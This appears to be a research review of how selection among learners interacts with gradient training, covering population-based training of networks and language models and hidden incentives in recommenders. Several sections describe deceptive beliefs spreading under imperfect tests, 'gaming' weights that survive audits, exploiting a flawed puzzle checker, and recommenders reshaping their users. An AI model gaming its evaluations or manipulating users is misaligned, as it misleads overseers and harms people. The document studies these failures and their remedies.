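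The last set of simulations changed the tests over time. In some, new questions targeted deceptive beliefs that had become common. In others, the evaluator improved, meaning that the correlation between signal and value slowly rose. The table shows the differences from a baseline with neither change.

| Change | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Updated questions | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
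| Improving evaluator | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, plus mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

The improving evaluator reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, and all three changes together reduced it by 8.7 points. Updating the questions alone made matters worse, perhaps because it disrupted the population before better beliefs could spread. The combination may work because mutation supplies beliefs that the better evaluator can favour, but Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

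None of these models learns by gradient descent. Eicher compares mutation to fine-tuning and to changes in the training data, but mutation adds beliefs at random, whereas fine-tuning pushes a model towards whatever its reward favours. The simulations therefore don't show how fine-tuning would interact with selection. If the reward resembled the test, training would probably add high-signal beliefs directly, including deceptive ones, and reinforce selection. Training could instead oppose selection if the reward tracked true value better than the test did.

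### Selection at several levels

Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues (2024), in *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad*, ask when selection among groups conflicts with selection among their members. They extend the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model in which a population of fixed size fills each place in the next generation by copying a parent, with fitter parents more likely to be copied. In their version, individuals belong to groups, which can belong to larger groups. At each step one level, chosen at random, reproduces. The fitness of a group $x$ at level $l$ is:

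$$f_l(x) = \kappa\,\psi(x) + \sum_i f_{l-1}(x_i)$$

The sum is the total fitness of the group's members $x_i$. The function $\psi$ measures how similar the members are, and $\kappa$ is the size of the bonus for similarity.

When $\kappa = 0$, a group's fitness is the sum of its members' fitnesses. Warrell and colleagues prove that, without mutation, average fitness is then never expected to fall at any level, so the levels cooperate. A large $\kappa$ can make them conflict, because a uniform group of weak members may be fitter than a mixed group that contains a strong one.

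For example, take a strong type with fitness 3 and a weak type with fitness 2, as different from each other as the model allows. One group has a member of each type, and the other has two weak members, so the strong type makes up 25% of the population. With these invented numbers, the expected share of the strong type after one step is:

| $\kappa$ | Fitness of mixed group | Fitness of uniform group | Strong type if groups reproduce | Strong type if members reproduce |
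|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 27.8% | 30% |
| 20 | 15 | 24 | 19.2% | 30% |

With the larger bonus, selection among groups removes the strong type while selection among members spreads it. If reproduction is equally likely at both levels, the strong type's expected share falls slightly, to 24.6%.

Warrell and colleagues state that above some value of $\kappa$, every level below the highest one that reproduces has population states in which its average fitness is expected to fall. At that highest level, they found no such states with two types in groups of two, but did find them in larger groups. But the claim about lower levels seems too general. Their proof relies on uniform groups crowding out mixed ones almost completely when the bonus is large, and in the example the mixed group still gets at least a third of the copies however large $\kappa$ is. If the strong type were at least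 twice as fit as the weak one, its share would never be expected to fall.

They also ran five simulations of candidate routes between five cities. Fitness appeared to rise at every level in one run, while in others it rose at some levels and fell at others. Each run lasted only five steps, so they illustrate possible conflict but provide little evidence of how common it is. A developer who prefers training runs whose checkpoints behave alike is applying something like the similarity bonus, and might reject a run because it contains one unusually good checkpoint.

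*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes a formal multilevel Price equation for firms that use AI. It has a term for selection between groups, separate terms for selection among people and among AI systems within groups, and two cross terms. One cross term relates people's fitness to the performance of AI systems, and the other relates the fitness of AI systems to people's performance. These cross terms follow from the Price equation if each unit is a pair of one person and one AI system, and the pair's fitness and performance are the sums of its members' values, but they don't appear if people and AI systems are separate members of a group. Harré's version has no transmission term, so it leaves out what the AI systems learn. Estimating its terms for a real firm would require records of how fitness and performance vary together.

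### Training much faster than selection

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) includes gradient descent in a simplified model of population-based training. Each learner has weights $\theta$ and hyperparameters $h$. Noisy gradient steps lower a loss $L$, and occasionally the algorithm replaces a learner with a copy of another. A learner's chance of being copied is proportional to $e^F$, where $F$ is a separate fitness score, such as performance on validation data. The algorithm copies the weights exactly but changes the hyperparameters slightly at random.

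As the number of learners grows and the interval between rounds of selection shrinks, the population's random behaviour averages out. Borghi and colleagues prove that it approaches a smooth distribution $f$ that follows a deterministic equation, if the gradient noise is simple and the loss and fitness don't change too steeply. They then speed up training by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,T[f] + E[f]$$

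Here $T$ is the effect of training, and $E$ is the effect of selection and mutation. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, training becomes so fast that the weights always have time to settle. In the simplest case, they settle into a distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta L(\theta,h)}$, where $\beta$ is larger when the gradient noise is smaller. Writing that distribution as $\mu(\theta|h)$, selection then acts only on the hyperparameters, through an effective fitness:

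$$\bar F(h) = \log \int e^{F(\theta,h)}\,\mu(\theta|h)\,d\theta$$

This derivation assumes that the weights have settled. Borghi and colleagues prove that, under the resulting equation, the population's average hyperparameters move towards the best setting at an exponential rate if there is a single best setting and selection is strong enough.

In this limit, training can undo selection against an unintended trait. Suppose weights are either honest or gaming, and gaming weights have a loss lower by 1. With $\beta = 1$, training settles at 73% gaming. An audit then gives honest learners a fitness score higher by 1, which makes each of them $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to be copied as a gaming learner. Copying alone cuts gaming to 50%, but further training returns it to 73%. Although copies inherit trained weights, the population behaves as if learning were nonheritable, because training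 quickly erases the effect of selection.

Selection can still help by changing the hyperparameters. Suppose another setting, perhaps one with a penalty for gaming, gives both kinds of weights the same loss. Training then settles at 50% gaming, and the effective fitness is 0.62 instead of 0.38. Learners with this setting get about 27% more copies, so the setting spreads. Gaming falls towards 50% and stays there unless mutation produces a better setting.

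Real training is unlikely to reach this limit. Borghi and colleagues give about 10,000 training steps as a typical interval between rounds of selection, and large networks probably need far longer to settle, if they settle at all. If selection happens before a network settles, choosing honest weights could have a lasting benefit. The tests of the theory used two simple mathematical functions and a task of balancing a pole on a cart, so they don't show how close large models come to the limit.

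### Which assumptions drive the results

These models differ most in what can change inside an individual. Hinton and Nowlan use the same target for learning and selection, so the two can't favour different networks. Their result also depends on a search space with a single spike, where an organism gains no fitness from learning any other network. According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), most simulations of the Baldwin effect still use bit strings and environments that change slowly or not at all.

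Eicher's results depend mainly on how well the test signal tracks true value, and on the rule that true value never affects copying. If users abandoned models that did serious harm, selection would act on true value directly, and the most harmful beliefs might not spread. Eicher suggests adding such a penalty. The simulated beliefs also act independently, whereas a network's traits share weights.

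In Warrell and colleagues' work, conflict depends on the similarity bonus, and the proofs leave out any change within members. In the fast-training limit of Borghi and colleagues, the inner loop always runs to completion, so selection can change only the settings. Developers usually work between these extremes, training for a limited time on one score, selecting by another, and passing on the trained weights. The equation that Borghi and colleagues derive before taking the limit covers this case, but their convergence result doesn't.

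## Experiments: copying the best learners during training

In experiments on real networks, the inner and outer loops of population-based training (PBT) have mostly reinforced each other. However, frequent selection can favour learners that will improve little with further training.

### Train, evaluate, copy, perturb

In the original algorithm of Jaderberg and colleagues, each learner repeats four steps:

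1. It trains by ordinary gradient steps with its own hyperparameters, such as the learning rate.
2. The algorithm scores it on the measure that the developers care about.
3. If its score is low compared with the others, it copies the weights and hyperparameters of a better learner.
4. After copying, it changes the hyperparameters slightly at random and resumes training.

In one version, a learner in the bottom fifth copied a random learner from the top fifth, then multiplied each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2.

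In a translation experiment, 32 learners trained on an ordinary loss, while selection used BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. BLEU on the test set reached 22.65, compared with 22.30 for a heavily tuned baseline. On 3D navigation and memory tasks, 40 learners reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search over hyperparameters.

A toy example from Jaderberg and colleagues shows how the loops can help each other. Two learners try to maximise $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, but one's training improves only the first weight and the other's only the second. Both weights start at 0.9, so a learner training alone gets no further than 0.39. When the weaker learner copies the better one's solution every four steps and slightly changes its own direction of training, the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2, mostly because of the copying.

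### Eight language models that copy one another

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies PBT to reinforcement learning on four benchmarks. Enigmata consists of logic puzzles, and Nemotron mixes science, maths, coding and instruction following. In Gaia2 and AppWorld, the model acts as a personal assistant in simulated apps. Each learner works alone, unlike in populations where agents interact.

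Eight learners formed a population, and another eight trained independently with the same computing resources. Each learner ran on four GPUs. Runs lasted 66 hours and used models with 4 billion parameters, except on Gaia2, where they lasted 90 hours and used models with 9 billion.

The reward applies to single responses, while selection uses a learner's average score on a separate validation set. On Enigmata, this set has 229 puzzles with two responses each. Xu and colleagues call the average validation score "fitness", although in the Price equation fitness is the number of copies a learner leaves. On AppWorld, the two scores also treat partial success differently, since a response that passes three of four checks earns a reward of 0.75 but counts as a failure in the validation score.

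After each new validation score, a learner compares itself with the others at the same amount of running time. It changes nothing unless it is in the bottom quarter. If it is, two thresholds determine what happens, where $b$ is the best score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores:

$$\tau_{\text{mut}} = \max(0.1\,s,\ 0.02\,b) \qquad \tau_{\text{sel}} = \max(s,\ 0.05\,b)$$

A learner that trails the best by more than $\tau_{\text{mut}}$ mutates, meaning it keeps its weights but randomly changes some of its settings. If it trails by more than $\tau_{\text{sel}}$, it instead copies another learner's weights, takes each setting from itself or the other learner with equal probability, and then mutates. Suppose the eight scores are 80, 79, 79, 78, 78, 78, 77 and 72. The standard deviation is about 2.3, so the thresholds are 1.6 and 4 points. The learner with 77 mutates. The learner with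 72 copies from a random choice among the top three learners and up to ten earlier checkpoints that scored at least as high as the current best.

The population had a higher average than the independent learners on all four benchmarks. The evidence for Gaia2 is a set of learning curves. For the other three, the table gives test scores averaged over the last fifth of training. The "best" learner is the one with the highest validation average.

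| Test | Independent, average | Population, average | Independent, best | Population, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.40% | 77.59% | 78.00% | 78.12% |
| Nemotron | 49.28% | 60.57% | 56.81% | 62.03% |
| AppWorld, normal | 76.99% | 84.73% | 78.47% | 86.90% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.83% | 63.18% | 68.35% | 64.24% |

The averages overstate the benefit to a developer who needs only one model and would keep the best of the eight. On Enigmata, training the models independently and choosing the best at the end worked almost as well as selecting throughout training, and on AppWorld's harder test it worked better. Selecting throughout was clearly better on Nemotron and on AppWorld's normal test.

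### Discarding runs that training has begun to harm

The advantage was much larger when training started from poor settings. Xu and colleagues repeated the Enigmata experiment with a higher learning rate, looser limits on each update and smaller batches. They also tested a version with selection but no mutation.

| Enigmata, test accuracy | Tuned start, average | Poor start, average | Poor start, best | Poor start, worst |
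|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 75.40% | 40.87% | 45.86% | 26.70% |
| Selection only | 77.73% | 70.07% | 70.47% | 69.68% |
| Selection and mutation | 77.59% | 76.40% | 76.74% | 75.79% |

With poor starting settings, the independent learners improved at first, then got much worse and never recovered. Choosing the best of them late in training would have given only 46% accuracy. Selection during training raised the average to 70%, even though all eight learners kept the same poor settings and selection could act only on chance differences in their weights. A learner in decline could take the weights of one that was still doing well, or go back to an earlier checkpoint, much like early stopping followed by more training. Mutation added another six points by changing the settings. The median learning rate, for example, ended at about a quarter of its starting value.

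Training and selection reinforced each other on accuracy in these runs. Gradient steps improved the learners that were still stable, and selection copied those learners and discarded the ones that training had begun to harm. The Price equation leaves out what would have happened to the discarded learners, so its transmission term can be positive even if further training would make the average learner worse.

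On Enigmata, the same checking program produces both the reward and the validation score, so the two loops could also have reinforced each other by both favoring models that exploit flaws in Enigmata. In the original data, about half the boards of one sliding puzzle were unsolvable, so a model could get about half the marks for that puzzle by always answering "no solution". Xu and colleagues fixed this before their main experiments.

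The published results don't include the terms of the Price equation, so the size of each contribution is unknown. The selection term, $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$, requires each learner's accuracy just before selection and the number of copies it left. The transmission term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, requires the change in accuracy along each surviving lineage until the next selection. The software kept every validation score and could trace lineages, so someone with the records could probably calculate both terms. They would first have to group the learners' decisions into rounds, because learners make them at different times. The results do include the number of replacements, 82 in the eight-learner Enigmata run, but not how much those replacements changed average accuracy.

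Splitting the transmission term into $\operatorname{Cov}(w,\Delta z)$ and $\mathrm{E}(\Delta z)$ would require another experiment in which some discarded learners kept training. The independent runs can only partly replace it, because they show that uninterrupted training from the poor start usually fails, but not what would have happened to the particular learners that selection removed.

### Better settings or better weights

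Better final settings explain only part of the population's gain on Nemotron. Xu and colleagues combined the population's final settings into a single set, using medians and majority votes, and trained eight new independent learners with that set from the beginning. The new learners did better than the original independent ones but worse than the population.

In another test, learners could mutate their settings but never copy anything from each other. They averaged 52.19%, compared with 49.28% for the independent learners and 60.57% for the full method. Most of the gain on Nemotron therefore depended on copying.

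The transferred-settings test used settings from the end of training throughout, but the best settings can change during training. The test therefore leaves open whether changing the settings along the way matters. In the Enigmata population, the learning rate rose early and then fell, and the number of responses per task tended to increase later. A more demanding test would train a new model with the best lineage's full sequence of settings, without copying any weights.

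A small part of the gain may also come from changes to the temperature used in evaluation, which controls how random a model's responses are, rather than from learning. Mutation could change this setting. With the temperature fixed, the Nemotron average was 58.60%, about two points lower but still well above that of the independent learners.

### Early cuts in the learning rate

Selecting models by their current score can oppose later learning. With a high learning rate, the weights keep moving noisily, which lowers accuracy somewhat for now but lets the network find better solutions. Cutting the rate lets the weights settle, which raises accuracy at once but slows further progress.

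In this invented example, learner A keeps a high rate and gains three points per round. Learner B cuts its rate and gains five points in the first round, then one in each later round.

| Rounds of training | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 63% | 65% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 69% | 67% |
| 6 | 78% | 70% |

If selection replaces A with a copy of B after the first round, the average rises from 64% to 65%. In the next round, though, each learner gains one point, whereas the original pair would have gained two on average. $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$ is +1 and $\operatorname{Cov}(w,\Delta z)$ is −1, so the benefit disappears after one more round. By round six, both copies are at 70%, while A, which was improving faster, would have reached 78%.

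The problem can also reinforce itself. Copies inherit the low rate, and a mutation that raises it again usually lowers the score at first, so selection removes the mutation.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) demonstrated this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Dalibard and Jaderberg trained populations of 50 image classifiers and let PBT adjust the learning rate. PBT began cutting the rate almost immediately. The hand-tuned schedule they used for comparison held the rate high after a short warm-up, then divided it by ten three times, first after 30 passes through the data.

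They also ran the replay test, training networks from scratch with each schedule the populations had found. The PBT schedules gave a test accuracy of 71.69%, compared with 76.60% for the hand-tuned schedule. These networks inherited no weights, so the schedule alone accounts for the loss of about five points.

### Selecting for later performance

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the learners into a chain of groups. Learners in the first group compete on their current score, as in ordinary PBT. Learners in each later group compete on how quickly their weights would improve if trained with the previous group's settings.

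Separate workers called evaluators measure how fast each learner improves. An evaluator copies a learner's weights and trains them with the best settings from the preceding group. The algorithm compares the resulting learning curves from a point where their accuracy is similar, and favours the one that climbs higher in the same number of steps. A learner that improves quickly can therefore win despite a low current score. If an evaluator clearly outperforms the learner whose settings it borrowed, that learner takes over the evaluator's weights.

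With 18 evaluators and four groups of eight learners, FIRE PBT found schedules that scored 76.51% when replayed, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule. A smaller version with 22 workers reached 76.04%. The method works by estimating the future gains that ordinary PBT ignores, but the larger version used more than a third of its workers only for those estimates. The method also assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

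Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, avoid that assumption by letting some learners train for longer before judging them. Their method, MF-PBT, has four groups of eight learners, and each group undergoes selection at a different interval: every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million training steps. In each group, the bottom quarter copies the top quarter, and learners in the third quarter may copy a better learner from another group.

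A learner can copy weights from any other group, but it can copy that group's settings only if the group is selected less often than its own. When it copies weights from a group selected more often, it takes its settings from the best learner in its own group. Good weights can therefore spread to every group, but learning rates lowered for a quick gain can't spread to groups selected less often.

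Doulazmi and colleagues compared MF-PBT with PBT and random search by training simulated robots to move. Each method used 32 learners. In random search, the learners kept their initial settings and never copied each other. The scores are rewards, averaged over the middle half of seven repetitions.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
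|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, PBT was ahead of random search after 50 million steps but barely improved over the next 950 million. After a billion steps, PBT was behind random search on every task except Hopper. MF-PBT had the highest score on every task at both points.

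Selecting less often also helped ordinary PBT, although the best interval was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. The earlier argument that frequent audits are better at holding back an unwanted trait therefore applies only when the trait already lowers the score. If the harm appears later, frequent selection can spread the trait.

Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, tested populations of eight and also found that the best interval varied by task. Their method begins with frequent selection, and when progress stalls, it restarts from partly reset weights and doubles the interval. Across eight tasks, it outperformed five earlier versions of PBT whose intervals had not been tuned. FIRE PBT did worst, probably because dividing eight learners into groups left too few in each. In an earlier paper,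 *To be greedy, or not to be* (2025), the same researchers concluded that no existing version was best both when short-term gains help later performance and when they harm it.

Xu and colleagues didn't test different selection intervals. The learning rate rose early on Enigmata, which suggests that their population avoided an immediate cut, but slower selection might still have done better in a longer run.

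### Luck in training and luck in scoring

Copying a learner that did better by luck helps when the luck improved its weights. For example, a robot controller that happens to discover a good way of walking has that skill in its weights, so its copies benefit too. In one experiment, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every learner the same fixed settings and copied only the weights. PBT still beat independent training on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. It did worse on some other tasks because repeated copying had made the learners too alike to find better solutions.

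A model's lucky score doesn't carry over to its copies. *What Broke & Why* describes a 36-question test with a 95% margin of error of about ±16 points. Peak scores on it fell by 7 to 11 points when the developers used 500 samples, and the differences between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise.

The thresholds that Xu and colleagues use reduce accidental replacements but probably don't prevent them. If a learner's true accuracy is 80% and its 458 validation responses on Enigmata are independent, the standard error is about 1.9 points. The best and worst of eight equally good learners would then differ by about 5 points on average, which is more than the 4-point threshold for replacement. With AppWorld's 110 responses, the average difference would be about 11 points. Because all the learners answer the same questions, the actual differences are probably somewhat smaller. Replacing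 one good learner with another does no immediate harm, but it reduces the variation among learners. Allowing old checkpoints to be copied may add to the problem, since a checkpoint with an unusually lucky score keeps that score.

More validation data can help, but the gains may be small when the candidates come from one run. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied 60 fine-tuning runs on maths. Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on roughly 300 examples instead of 32 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points. Yet the chosen checkpoints were only 0.01 points better than the final ones (95% confidence interval −0.33 to +0.35). Differences between reinforcement-learning runs can be much larger, as on Nemotron, so selection among runs may help more.

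Another approach is to make selection less strict. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019), Li, Dalibard and colleagues had each learner compete against one randomly chosen opponent, so a weak learner could survive if it met a weaker one. *Population Based Training for Data Augmentation and Regularization in Speech Recognition* (2020) used this scheme and found that models spared this way sometimes became better in the long run. A third option is to average a learner's score over many training states instead of measuring it at one moment. In small experiments by Borghi and colleagues, estimates of this average could improve selection.

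Larger populations also usually help. Jaderberg and colleagues got variable and sometimes poor results with ten or fewer learners, but consistent gains with 20 to 40. When Xu and colleagues increased their Enigmata population from 8 to 16, the highest single test score rose from 79.36% to 80.96%, although part of that rise could come from taking the maximum of more scores.

Learners that copy one another, like checkpoints from a single run, are not independent trials. In a Nemotron experiment with 9-billion-parameter models, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points among the learners that copied one another and 3.4 points among the independent learners. Repeating the whole experiment with a new random seed gives better evidence of consistency than the 0.6-point deviation does. For the smaller model on Nemotron, the repetition averaged 59.76%, close to the original 60.57%.

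## Experiments: selection between learners rewards what each training step penalises

Training and selection can oppose each other even when both use the same score. This happens when a learner's actions affect its later scores, because a gradient step may include only an action's immediate effect, while selection also includes its later effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this in an early experiment with very small learners, some with only one adjustable number.

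### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

A system that recommends news articles can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its users or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. Driving users away is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such shifts aren't always harmful. A good collision-warning system changes its own inputs by preventing crashes, which is its purpose.

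Krueger and colleagues define an incentive for a behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve the score, whether or not the learner wants anything. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. If a recommender trains only on the accuracy of its current prediction, the incentive to drive users away is present but hidden, because no training step depends on who visits next. Changing the training procedure can reveal the incentive even if the scoring rule stays the same.

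A learner may also not act on a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn, or by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that any revealed incentive should show up in the learner's behaviour. A learner fails a test if it gives up some of its immediate score to get easier inputs later.

### A dilemma against one's own last move

One test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here each learner plays against its own previous action:

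| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did on the previous step, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward on the next step. A learner that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2.

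The learner has no inputs and a single weight, which sets its probability of defecting. It trains with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and counts only the reward from the same step as the action. Such a learner should end up defecting, so cooperation counts as failing the test. Cooperation represents a recommender accepting worse predictions now in exchange for more predictable users later.

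With $p$ as the probability of cooperating, the Price equation has two terms of opposite sign:

$$\Delta\bar p = \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(w,p)}_{\text{selection, positive}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta p)}_{\text{training, negative}}$$

The selection term tends to be positive because a learner with a steady $p$ earns $(p-1)/2$ per step on average, which rises with $p$. The training term is negative because each gradient step treats the previous action as fixed, so it registers only the cost of cooperating. For this learner, the average change from one step is:

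$$\Delta p \approx -\frac{\eta}{2}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Suppose five learners cooperate 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and selection replaces the one with the lowest average reward with a copy of the one with the highest. Average cooperation rises from 50% to 66%. At a learning rate of 1, one gradient step then lowers it by about 1.7 points, and ten steps lower it by about 16, which cancels the gain from selection. At a learning rate of 0.1, this would take about a hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues started their learners with learning rates between 0.01 and 1.

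The formula also shows that training has little effect on a learner that already cooperates almost always. At $p = 0.9$, a step lowers cooperation by only about an eighth as much as at $p = 0.5$, so training is slow to remove a strongly cooperative policy once selection has spread it.

Whether training and selection oppose each other depends on how much reward cooperating loses and when its benefit comes. If cooperating reduced the immediate reward by more than 1, both would favour defection, and if its benefit came immediately, both would favour cooperation. Krueger and colleagues also ran versions in which cooperating lost no reward or brought its benefit immediately, to help separate a real bias towards cooperation from chance and poor optimisation.

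### A prediction that makes the next one easier

The other test uses supervised learning. On each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step instead of random.

A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but it removes the variance of the first number from the error on the next step. If that variance is 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected total error of 2 per step, compared with about 1.25 for one that keeps its second prediction just above 0.5. Gradient descent still pulls the second prediction towards zero, because the gradient leaves out the effect on the next step.

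### Larger populations and more frequent selection

Without selection among learners, the ordinary algorithms passed both tests, and the hidden incentives almost never affected their behaviour. Krueger and colleagues then kept the loss and rewards the same but added selection by PBT, which also adjusted the learning rate. Many of the larger populations now failed, with learners cooperating in the dilemma and making high second predictions in the other test.

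Failures became more common as populations grew from 10 to 100 to 1,000 learners. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for selection to copy. With the random starting weights used in the dilemma, the most cooperative of 10 learners would typically start out cooperating about 82% of the time, compared with about 96% for the most cooperative of 1,000.

Failures also became more common when selection was more frequent. Cooperation brings benefits on the very next step, so even frequent selection can favour it, and training has less time to reduce it between rounds. Frank's model of competition within and between groups predicts an effect in the same direction. In the experiments on learning rates, by contrast, frequent selection favoured quick gains over the benefits of a high learning rate, which appear only after a great many steps.

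### Two ways for selection to pick up a later reward

Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favours cooperation partly because a learner's current policy is correlated with its past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step as well, so its current reward tends to be higher. They suggest this second cause because the failures are not fully explained by selection judging learners over a longer period than a gradient step does. PBT scored each learner only on its reward at the last step before selection, and populations failed even when selection followed every step.

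They illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The example has no training, and selection follows every step. The table continues the example until the defectors are gone.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Each of the others | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | 0 | 1 copies 2, with no effect |
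| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | 0 | 1 becomes a copy of a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | 0 | 1 copies a cooperator, with no effect |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | 0 | 2 becomes a copy of a cooperator |

Defecting increases a learner's reward for one step, which is long enough for selection to copy it once. After that, each defector's own previous defection lowers its reward, and selection replaces it. In the real experiment, most learners sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected, so the reward from one step was a much noisier guide to their usual behaviour.

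Krueger and colleagues ran a control experiment for each explanation. To test the effect of the longer period, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE. This loop adjusted the weights to raise the total reward since its last update. Learners cooperated when this total covered several steps, but not when it covered only one. A longer period can therefore produce failures even when no learners are copied.

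One experiment tested the correlation by removing the outer loop and training single learners with Q-learning. This algorithm averages the rewards that each action has earned and usually chooses the action with the higher average. Here it chose at random 10% of the time and ignored all later rewards. If cooperation and defection had been equally common on the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat itself, so most of its defections follow other defections and earn −1/2, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0.

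In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, and the averages for the two actions stayed almost equal. During a cooperative stretch, occasional defections each earn 1/2 and raise the average for defecting until the learner switches. Repeated defection then earns −1/2 and lowers that average again. Some runs were still cooperating after 50,000 steps.

This failure was less common in a larger set of 30 runs, which included the original five. Ten learners mostly cooperated. All of them began as if they had just cooperated, with one artificial memory of defecting and earning −1/2. Without this set-up, the learners always ended up defecting. Correlation alone can therefore reveal the incentive, even with no selection among learners, but it seems to do so only in narrow conditions. Neither control measures how much each cause contributed to the failures under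 PBT.

### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next.

Rotation makes selection favour defection in the dilemma, as training already did, so the two reinforce each other on the intended behaviour. A lone defector among cooperators keeps arriving where someone else has just cooperated, so it earns 1/2 on every step, while the cooperator that follows it earns −1.

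In both tests, rotation brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of learners without PBT. It also kept every Q-learning run from becoming mostly cooperative. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection. With 10 learners and selection after every step, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. This may be partly because chance has more influence on which learners survive when there are only 10.

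### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. On each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The top article then makes users of that type more or less likely to return, depending on how much it interests them, and always increases their interest in articles of its type.

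The recommender was a small network trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners with and without selection, in 20 trials with matched random seeds. Every ten steps, selection copied the weights of the most accurate learners without changing any settings.

With selection, accuracy rose faster, and the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. Interests changed more overall, too. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

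More accurate recommenders might change their users more even without selection, so it is more useful to compare equally accurate learners. Learners under selection caused less change than the others when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues take this as a sign that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

The simulation is weaker evidence than the dilemma that selection and training oppose each other. Its rules guarantee that users change no matter which articles the recommender shows, and a training step towards better click predictions doesn't clearly push against that change. Selection therefore seems to have added a pressure that training lacked, rather than overcome an opposing one. The result held only if user types were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual users'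 interests. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality.

Rotation had no significant effect here on the speed or size of the changes under selection, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. All the copies of the service began with the same users, but their audiences then became different, so a recommender suited to one audience could be wrong for the next. Real services would probably have the same problem, since their users differ by country, language and age.

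### Related work since 2020

The neighbouring field of performative prediction studies models whose predictions change the data they later meet. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) uses the field's standard measure, the average loss on the data that a model itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big]$$

Here $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights $\theta$. Changing the weights affects this average directly, through the loss on each example, and indirectly, through the data. In the dilemma, where the score is a reward, a small increase in $p$ has a direct effect of −1/2 per unit and an indirect effect of +1. Training follows only the direct effect, while selection responds to the sum, +1/2. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*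 finds that a learner that accounts for both effects makes different predictions and changes how the data evolve, and that these differences compound over successive deployments.

According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field looks for algorithms whose models perform well on the data they induce. Krueger and colleagues worry about models that perform well because they change the data, since a model can also improve its performance by making users more predictable.

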